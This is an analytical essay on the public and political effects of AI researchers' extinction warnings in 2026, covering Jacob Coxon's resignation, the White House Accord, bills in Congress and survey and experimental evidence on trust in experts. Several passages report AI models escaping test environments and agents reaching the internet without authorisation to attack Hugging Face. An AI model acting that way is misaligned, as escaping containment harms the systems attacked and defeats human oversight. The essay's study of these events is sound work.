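Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six, so he gave them up by resigning. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and two more months of work might have earned him a lot of money. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but he had attacked OpenAI just as publicly.

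The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Many may only have scrolled past, so the number is a poor guide to how many read the warning or believed it. Even so, Coxon reached this audience while almost unknown outside the industry, whereas Linus Pauling, already a Nobel laureate, spent months collecting 11,000 signatures against nuclear testing.

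Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger leads the company's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Hubinger said this publicly while leading the work on the problem, whereas Truman's advisers in 1949 obeyed his order not to discuss the hydrogen bomb.

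Researchers outside Anthropic also supported Coxon. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential paper on AI safety with Dario Amodei in 2016, said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed a longer warning later that month.

### The attack on his motives

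Sceptics have long suspected AI companies of talking about extinction to make their products seem powerful. Coxon wrote that his warning was not a "marketing stunt", and he was easy to believe because he had lost shares.

Ben Goertzel, an AI developer who wants to build machines with human-level intelligence, accused Coxon of being a long-standing believer in AI doom who had joined the companies with his mind made up and timed his resignation for maximum effect. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), he linked Coxon to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and includes many people who see AI as the greatest threat to humanity's future. As evidence, he cited a 2021 fellowship at a London college for people who want to change politics, and a scholarship the following year from a foundation that supports the movement.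 He admitted that the exact amount of the scholarship was "online gossip". He also noted that Coxon had told Time he hoped to do work like that of the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes forecasts of how AI might develop.

Mehta and Winship argue that a speaker needs good intentions, capability and membership of the community concerned. Goertzel conceded that Coxon had the first two, since he thought Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt and said he would probably hire him if Coxon were not a "doomer". He disputed the third, presenting Coxon as an activist who had entered the profession from outside. If Goertzel was right, it was a mistake to see Coxon as an ordinary programmer alarmed by his own work, and his resignation was weaker evidence that the work is alarming. But Coxon's beliefs in 2021 had no bearing on Hubinger's confirmation that Anthropic lacked a plan.

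On 17 September Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, extended the suspicion to organisations that warn about AI. Coxon's case does not fit this suspicion well, because he told investors just before a share sale that Anthropic was gambling with their lives, which was unlikely to help the company.

### Congress and Trump's first reaction

Within three days dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, describes how little they agreed on what to do:

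- Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session of Congress on AI.
- Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted a bill he had already introduced, which would require developers to build a human-operated "kill switch" into every AI system.
- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who had introduced that bill with him, called for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking" and said the country needed AI to flourish.
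- Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, proposed a special committee on AI with members from both parties.
- Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

The Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections. Its Speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to use some of that time for a bill on the data centres that AI runs on, but did not indicate that he wanted to regulate AI more broadly. Many Democrats were already talking about 2027, when they hoped to be in the majority. Hakeem Jeffries, their leader in the House, had not decided whether to set up the special committee if they won.

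The warning also put some people off. The senior Democrat on one committee, who did not want to be named, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The same lawmaker supported a special committee, partly because it would save their own staff from having to learn about AI. Scientists who think extinction is possible can't easily avoid this problem. If they leave out the worst case, as Bengio's international report partly does by setting out the disagreements among experts, they are not telling officials what they most fear.

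President Trump was not persuaded either. He had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering, Hallas (2026) reported on 14 September in *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate*.

### The September paper

Two weeks later, on 28 September, more than twenty researchers published a paper on AI systems that do AI research. They included Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who is also Meta's vice president of AI research. The researchers wrote in a personal capacity for a University of Cambridge programme on AI science and policy.

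Stan (2026) summarises the researchers' argument in *The window for action may close*. An AI system that can do research helps build a better system, which then does research faster. The researchers thought this might set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress took months or less. They expected it to bring medical cures sooner, but feared that society would not have time to adapt, that people might lose control of the systems, and that whoever owned them might escape the usual checks on power.

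They supported this with data from Anthropic, where AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to more than 80 per cent in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of research and development work that AI did with only light human supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent. Some of their extrapolations suggested that AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. One company might then have an AI workforce equal to millions of top human researchers.

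The researchers rightly called these extrapolations tentative. Five months is a short period from which to project two years ahead, and an AI system that writes most of the code may still depend on people to decide which experiments are worth running. But the paper clearly improved on the one-sentence statement of 2023, because it gave critics a mechanism and some numbers to dispute. The researchers also gave governments a reason not to wait for proof, arguing that it might be too late to act once an intelligence explosion had started. Franck's committee had made a similar case for acting before the first use of the bomb.

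### The White House Accord

The next day Trump met the heads of the leading American AI companies at the White House and announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed it for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, by then part of his rocket company SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

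The accord fills one page. It has four layers, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Each company promised to put "robust internal controls" in place, have its own people monitor them, bring in an external auditor to assess whether they worked, and create a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The signers left open the possibility of making these steps law later. None of the steps required a company to slow down or withhold a dangerous model.

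The external audits were the most substantial of these promises. California and New York had both dropped compulsory external audits from their AI legislation, and the accord revived the idea only as a promise.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". He said he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee it, and would also appoint a committee of about ten people to monitor the whole effort. A moral obligation can restrain a company that would be ashamed to break its word, but Google had already dropped its promise not to develop AI weapons. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety (Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

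On the same day, Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explained in *AISN #83*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, that the accord therefore covers AI in general. The order makes it harder to campaign for a ban on superintelligence in the older sense, because in official American usage campaigners now seem to be asking for a ban on all AI.

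Trump was less willing to make agreements abroad. By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). "Pacing the Frontier" had called for an international effort, so this was a setback for its signers. If the American companies agreed to slow down without China, they could still cite Chinese companies as a reason to abandon the agreement.

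### Huang, Hinton and the October letter

Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train AI, and Huang spoke for the part of the industry that thought the warnings had gone too far. In a September interview with the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein, he singled out Hinton. "All of his predictions have been wrong," he said. "Enough predictions." Hinton had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10 to 20 per cent, which Huang said was not grounded in science. He also said in the interview that AI laboratories that lacked control of their models should not release them.

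Hinton answered in a *Guardian* interview on 13 October, which Constantin (2026) describes in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. He said he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. He added that a few years earlier people had dismissed as science fiction the idea of rogue AI agents learning to talk to each other, "and it's all happened".

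Huang was right that the percentage is not a scientific measurement. A bus company can count its crashes, but nobody has a record of past AI takeovers from which to calculate the odds, so Hinton's and Hubinger's figures are personal judgements. But the same lack of evidence makes it impossible to show that the risk is small, so the point helps Huang less than he seemed to think. His claim that all of Hinton's predictions had failed was also strange, since AI agents had already escaped OpenAI's limits and attacked the company Hugging Face. The bus comparison is weak for another reason, which is that a passenger can wait for the next bus, but a country that declines to build advanced AI may still suffer the consequences if another country builds it.

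In the same interview, Hinton insulted Trump personally and said that Trump understood "almost nothing" about AI. Many of Trump's opponents probably enjoyed this, but it can't have improved Hinton's chances of persuading the government that mattered most to his case.

On the day the interview appeared, Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists published a letter with a more limited request. They asked for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record containment failures. Containment here means keeping a model in a closed system where it cannot reach the internet or other people's computers.

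This proposal was more practical than the calls for a pause in 2023 and a ban on superintelligence in 2025. The scientists did not ask any company to stop, and they could cite real incidents, as campaigners against nuclear tests had cited the Lucky Dragon. The body would have far less power than the Atomic Development Authority of the 1946 plan, which would have owned the dangerous plants. But a shared record of failures would give governments evidence beyond the companies' own announcements. The body is still a proposal, and Trump had already turned down cooperation with the country whose membership would matter most after America's.

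By then some campaigners had decided to go to the public instead. Hiscott and Hendrycks announced Team Human, a movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

### The election and the bills in Congress

The Democrats won the midterm elections on 3 November. Technology shares fell sharply two days later, and Reuters listed the Democratic victory among investors' worries because it might slow data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*). The new Congress does not meet until January 2027, so the result could not change any law in 2026.

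Members of the outgoing Congress had put forward several bills by early December, but none had become law. The publication Transformer compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The Sanders and Casar bill, introduced in September, goes much further.

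| Proposal | Distinctive terms | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan, revised version) | Sets no binding federal safety standards, though the government could still block dangerous models | Proposed |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability when models harm third parties in ways the developer did not intend; power to limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican supporter |
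| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and on systems with certain "precursor" traits; a pause in advanced AI development; a Department of Artificial Intelligence | Introduced, not law |

The first three bills would all give the government a power that Newsom rejected in California in 2024, when he vetoed a bill that forbade the release of models posing an unreasonable risk. Their chances are hard to judge. Trump would have to sign any of them, and he had just told the companies to police themselves. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which is a long time if the September paper's extrapolations are even roughly right.

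### Pressure on Anthropic

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic, the company whose leaders had warned most often about the risks, "not a safe AI company". The statement criticised Anthropic for warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed out that in February Anthropic had dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* named the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark among the signers. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

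Amodei had signed the same organisation's statement on extinction in 2023, when company heads and their critics could still agree on a single sentence. By late 2026 the critics no longer accepted a warning as proof of good intentions. The later list of signers is harder to interpret because it also includes people who want AI development to go faster. They presumably signed because they disliked Anthropic's calls for regulation, so the number of signatures measures distrust of the company and can't be used to tell how many people wanted it to slow down.

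Bengio continued to speak to the public. On 24 November, CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026) introduced him as the most cited living scientist. He had about as much expert authority as any scientist can have, but no power over what the companies did next.

On 30 November Amodei announced in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He also paused the general release of new frontier models until the company had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, he said, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Smaller-scale research continued.

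The announcement came twelve days after the critics' statement, but nothing shows that the statement caused it. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. He had been calling for a slowdown for months, and a company about to sell shares has other reasons to look careful. The delay was voluntary, and he could reverse it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group that Coxon hoped to imitate, estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect may be this small partly because most of the work on the next model continued during the delay.

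On 3 December the White House set dates for carrying out the September accord. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work a month before the standards are settled. Both the accord and its dates are voluntary. The only legally binding federal measure since September was the order about the name "Super Intelligence", which applied only to the wording government agencies use.

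### What moved the government

Coxon's warning came before the calls for action in Congress and the accord, but so did that summer's security incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Basu treats the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of AI safety failures so far, and its terms support him. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits, which a government might ask of a company that had lost control of its product, but a government that believed Coxon's warning about extinction would have asked for much more.

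The pause letter of 2023 did not stop training at any major laboratory. But by late September 2026, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models, after about 1,200 of its agents reached the internet without authorisation in the Hugging Face incident.

Yet the incidents alone had not caused much alarm in Congress. Congressman Gottheimer called for mandatory rules in August, but dozens of members demanded urgent action only in the days after Coxon's post. The comparison is rough because August is a quiet month in Washington, but it suggests that the resignation affected when Congress paid attention, even if members took it seriously because of the incidents. Perrigo (2026), in *The AI Tipping Point*, credits Coxon with putting AI safety in the spotlight, a more modest claim than saying he changed policy.

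According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on 29 September that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Private warnings had failed inside a company much as they failed inside the government in 1945. This time, the public found out within months, and the incidents had made the warnings look right.

Lobbying by the companies best explains the form of the government's response. The accord contained only terms that they were willing to sign. Anthropic, which wanted more regulation than most of its rivals, was also trying to shape the law. In October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The bill would have allowed the government to block a model only if it proved to a court that a catastrophe was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws.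 Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. But the companies had been lobbying for years, so their lobbying does not explain why Trump invited them to the White House in September 2026.

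The coming election explains the date better. Trump announced the accord five weeks before the vote, with Speaker Johnson at the meeting, and Rugaber and colleagues say it was meant to address Americans' fears about AI. He could tell worried voters that he had acted, without supporting his opponents' bills. If that had been his only purpose, he could have dropped the accord after 3 November. The December deadlines suggest that somebody in the administration wanted the audits to happen, although the government gave up very little by setting them.

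Public opinion had also turned against parts of the industry before Coxon spoke. Residents in many places were fighting new data centres, and Johnson's choice of data centres for his September bill suggests he knew this. Like the suburban opponents of missile defence in 1968, these residents made a distant technology a local political issue, but their anger gave legislators no particular reason to think about audits or runaway research.

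The scientists' influence is easiest to see in what some legislators now want to forbid. In November Casar said that a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress, a narrower ban than the one he and Sanders had proposed in September. Researchers had been calling for this since at least the Beijing dialogue of March 2024, and the September paper explained why. The demand did not follow naturally from the fight over data centres or from the security incidents. Casar already agreed with the researchers, so his support is weaker evidence of their influence than Senator Dodd's change of position on nuclear fallout in 1963. The closest parallel to Dodd so far is the single Republican who supports the SAFE AI Act, which includes a power to limit how fast AI capabilities grow.

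## What surveys and experiments show about the effect of expert warnings

So much happened at once in the autumn of 2026 that it is hard to tell how much the warnings mattered. Surveys and experiments help, because researchers can show a warning to only some people, or ask the same questions before and after an event. They examine whether people trust AI researchers, whether warnings change what people think, and whether warnings change what officials do. Evidence on one of these questions does not settle the others, because people can trust a scientist and ignore the advice, or pick up a fear from somebody they distrust.

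### Trust in AI researchers

The most direct evidence on trust comes from a national panel of American adults. Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, compared opinions of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They asked 1,538 people about climate scientists in November 2023, then asked about AI scientists and scientists in general in February 2024 (1,555 people) and February 2025 (1,716 people). Respondents answered thirteen items on a scale of 1 to 5, where a higher score meant a better opinion.

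| Average score for | AI scientists, 2025 | Scientists in general, 2025 | Climate scientists, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Sharing the respondent's values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Lack of bias in their own area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Benefit to the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |

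Respondents rated AI scientists only about a quarter of a point below scientists in general on competence, but at least twice as far below them on trustworthiness and shared values. Americans therefore seem to grant AI scientists considerable expert authority but much less moral authority. Mehta and Winship argued that a speaker needs good intentions as well as capability, and many respondents doubted AI scientists' intentions. Opinions of AI scientists did not improve significantly between the two years, although many more people had used AI by the second.

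The low score for unintended consequences is hard to interpret, because a respondent who marks AI scientists down because their work may do unforeseen harm agrees with Geoffrey Hinton, who has also warned of such harm. The survey's main weakness is that it did not distinguish researchers who warn about AI from those who build it, and many people, including Hinton, have done both.

Opinions of AI scientists hardly depend on politics, which gives them one advantage over climate scientists. In 2025, liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did on the combined scale. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists.

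Scientists in general are well trusted in most of the world. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna, Mede and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 71,922 people, conducted almost entirely online between November 2022 and August 2023. Average trust was 3.62 on a five-point scale, and no country's average was low. Only 23 per cent of people disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and about as many took no side. Franck's committee apologised in 1945 for giving political advice, but most of the public today might be willing to hear such advice from scientists.

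It is doubtful that this goodwill extends to AI researchers. Cologna and her colleagues did not ask about separate fields, and they told respondents that scientists are people who study "nature, medicine, physics, economics, history, and psychology, among other things", a list that does not mention computing. They also found that people who thought science put too much effort into military technology trusted scientists less, which could affect trust in AI researchers whose employers sell to armies.

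### The cost of taking sides

In October 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* (Zhang, 2023) tested how the endorsement affected the journal's reputation. The experiment ran online from 28 July to 10 August 2021 with 4,260 American adults. Half read a summary of the endorsement, and the other half read about *Nature*'s new visual design.

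Reading about the endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in how well informed *Nature* was by 0.85 standard deviations, and their trust in its impartiality by 0.63. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread, and these are large effects. When Zhang offered Trump supporters articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of COVID-19, 23 per cent of those who had read about the endorsement asked for *Nature*'s, compared with 37 per cent of those who had not. Reading about the endorsement also lowered their trust in American scientists in general, by about 0.15 standard deviations.

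*Nature* gained almost nothing in return. Biden supporters trusted it only slightly more, and there was little sign that anyone changed their opinion of either candidate. The main limitation is that Zhang measured the effects only once, immediately after people read the message, so nobody knows how long they lasted. Biden supporters were also over-represented in the sample, and a less famous organisation might have done less damage to trust in scientists in general.

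Taking a position on policy appears to be safer. Zhang contrasts the result with an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues, who found that climate scientists lost little or no credibility by advocating particular policies. The AI researchers' open letters have mostly advocated policies, and the signers have included people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and the Duke of Sussex. Hinton came closer to taking a side when he insulted Trump in an interview in October 2026, three weeks before the midterm elections. An interview with one scientist matters much less than an endorsement by a leading journal, but Zhang's results suggest that it probably lost Hinton Republican listeners without winning him many others.

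If AI regulation becomes a Democratic cause, voters may hear a scientist's request for it as support for the Democrats. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) note that early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan. They tried to identify what triggers partisan division on a new issue by surveying 129 state legislators in 44 states and studying debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

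### Do warnings change minds?

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended an event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counter-arguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions afterward. Kestin and Soares gave the audience the same anonymous survey before and after the event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the results for the 89 people whose answers could be matched.

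The survey asked how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the fifteen people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Two of the ten people who called themselves experts lowered their estimate, and the other eight did not change it.

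The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from answering the same question twice, or from wanting to agree with a speaker who was still in the room. The speaker was also one of the study's two authors, and so was measuring their own persuasiveness. The audience had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and most of them were already worried. Even so, about 60 per cent of them did not change their answers after an hour of argument. The result for newcomers is more encouraging for people who issue warnings, because most of the public are newcomers, but it is based on only fifteen people.

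Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the effect of headlines in a larger set of experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments online between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines.

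The headlines about existential risk slightly raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the increase of 0.31 points was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

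Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, as Timnit Gebru and her colleagues had complained in 2023. They found no consistent evidence of such an effect. In the first experiment, the existential headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, they lowered the rating of how serious those harms would be by 0.42 points out of ten, a result just short of statistical significance after correction. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce that drop. Regardless of what they had read, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

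The participants were paid volunteers who answered immediately after reading, so the experiments cannot show whether the effect lasted a week. They also cannot show whether legislators, who have limited time, would neglect one danger to deal with another. The most important limitation is that Hoes and Gilardi varied the message but not its source, so their results cannot show whether people were responding to the standing of AI researchers or simply to frightening news.

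### What the polls can show

In July 2023, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement ranking extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to figures cited by Kestin and Soares. A year later, about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with it. Agreeing with a statement doesn't commit people to anything, and neither poll shows whether as many people would have agreed before scientists signed it.

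*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,519 American adults conducted in October 2025. Nearly 49 per cent rated AI's risk to society at one of the two highest levels, but only 24 per cent rated the risk to themselves that high. Republicans and Democrats differed by less than two percentage points on the risk to society.

The survey also allows a rough test of whether this worry comes from scientists. Eom and colleagues sorted respondents by the cultural authority they gave to science, which combined trust in scientific knowledge, deference to scientists in public decisions and confidence that science and technology do good. Of those who gave science the most authority, 48 per cent saw a high risk to society from AI, against 53 per cent of those who gave it the least. The opposite pattern would be expected if people worried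 mainly because scientists had told them to. The test is imperfect, because people who expect technology to do good will probably worry less about AI for that reason alone, but it gives no support to the idea that the public's fear depends on respect for scientists.

Not everyone who fears AI supports regulating it. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) used a nationally representative American survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing it down or banning advanced systems. So were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. These are correlations, and the causation may run either way. If trust in companies does reduce support for regulation, a researcher who resigns in protest may persuade more people to want rules than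 a chief executive who gives the same warning.

In July 2026, Baeza Garcia reported strong bipartisan support for a federal AI agency and for a government-designed test of AI developers (*Artificial intelligence agency and safety rules have overwhelming support, poll shows*).

All of these polls came before Jacob Coxon's resignation that September, so they are only a baseline. A later poll that repeated the Wisconsin questions could show whether Americans had become more worried, but not whether Coxon or the September paper was the reason, because by then they had also heard about AI models breaking into other companies' computers and had been through an election campaign.

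### How far the experts disagree

Cross suggested that experts are most persuasive when they agree publicly, and AI researchers do not. According to Kestin and Soares, 1,321 AI researchers in a 2023 survey estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave much higher figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. The Harvard audience's median initial estimate was around 50 per cent, though they were asked to assume that nobody would restrain the companies.

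Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tried to find out what lies behind the disagreement. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at a leading machine learning conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements, including these:

| Statement | Agreed |
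|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AI systems will be tools without goals or drives of their own | 37% |
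| We can always just turn off AI systems that behave badly | 35% |

The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts see AI as a tool that people control, like other software. They tend to think the risks are overstated and want AI to advance quickly. Others expect advanced AI to act as an agent with drives of its own, and want it to advance more slowly. The two groups are closer than this sounds, since the percentages imply that at least a fifth of the experts thought both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe and that people exaggerate the danger.

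Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. For example, 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. This term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as avoiding being switched off. Experts who knew the term were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated.

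There are reasons to doubt that explanation. The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. It could also arise because people who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about its dangers. Field's own experiment also casts doubt on the explanation. Some experts read a short warning by Stuart Russell or another writer, and the others read a short, ordinary news article about AI. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on the experts' beliefs.

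The sample is the study's biggest weakness, because nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not answer, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The views are also out of date in at least one respect, because Field collected them before the security incidents of 2026. Experts who have since read about models escaping from a test environment may be less sure that people can always turn a model off.

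An official who consults these experts could find respectable support for almost any policy, as Truman could in 1949. The 77 per cent figure is still useful to people issuing warnings, because it shows a rare point of broad agreement among safety researchers, academics and industry engineers. They agree that researchers ought to be concerned, but a legislator cannot decide what to forbid on that basis alone.

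### What officials do

The best experiment on officials predates ChatGPT. For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank in late 2021 to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices across the United States. Some offices received expert information about AI, consisting of facts and a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as that of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they stressed economic competition or ethics.

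Schiff and Schiff then recorded who clicked on the links and who registered for or attended a webinar on AI. Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent and stories by 34 per cent, so the two worked about equally well. Ethical arguments attracted as much interest as economic ones among legislators of both parties. Legislators in states that had not yet passed laws on AI were more likely to respond.

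These percentages are relative. If five offices in every hundred had responded to the plain email, an increase of 28 per cent would mean between six and seven. The experiment's main weakness is that clicking on a link is very different from voting for a bill. The expert information also came from a think tank's fact sheet rather than from a famous scientist or a researcher who had just resigned, so the experiment tested the influence of knowledge more than that of authority.

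*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) advises campaigners not to underestimate stories. The nuclear record supports this, since the Lucky Dragon incident did more to alarm the world about fallout than any estimate of carbon-14. Coxon's resignation was also a story about a person, as well as an expert's opinion, which may help explain why Congress noticed it.

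A survey of local US officials found a much larger change but cannot show what caused it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall, from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 per cent among Democrats. The share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

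The second round took place in May and June 2023, soon after the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, and the extinction statement came out while it was under way. The change is hard to attribute to the scientists, because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had also appeared since the first round, and Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other influences. ChatGPT and everyday experience explain the officials' specific worries at least as well as the scientists' warnings do. Across both rounds, 83 per cent expected more surveillance and 69 per cent expected more misinformation. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and according to Haas, officials turn to experts when they face this kind of uncertainty.

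### Votes, laws and treaties

None of these studies traced the effect of a warning through to a vote, but an experiment could. The Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise* describes how Adam Zelizer, who studies how legislators make decisions, briefed about 75 members of a Southern state legislature. He prepared briefings on sixteen real bills and picked four at random for each legislator, so he could compare the positions of legislators who had been briefed on a bill with those of legislators who had not. In a similar experiment on an AI bill, a prominent AI researcher could brief some legislators, chosen at random, while an ordinary staff member gave others the same facts. A difference between the two groups would show what the researcher's standing added to the argument.

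Researchers could also test moral authority more directly than these studies did. They could show people the same warning, attributed to a scientist who had lost money by resigning, one who still worked for an AI company, or one with no connection to the industry. They could also repeat the warning over several months to see whether people stop listening when no catastrophe happens, as Jensen Huang evidently did.

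The effect of expert warnings on laws is harder to study than their effect on votes, because one person often decides whether a bill becomes law, as Gavin Newsom did when he vetoed SB 1047. Comparing states where scientists campaigned with states where they did not would help, as Haas recommended for countries. But New York largely copied California's law, so the two states are not independent cases.

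The effect of expert warnings on treaties is even harder to measure. All the officials in these studies were American, and none worked for the national government, let alone for China's or Russia's. Experimenters also can't randomly assign great powers to hear a warning. The evidence would have to come from the people who made the decision, such as the report in which Mikhail Millionshchikov credited the scientists' talks with helping to produce the ABM Treaty. Governments seldom release such papers while the debate continues.

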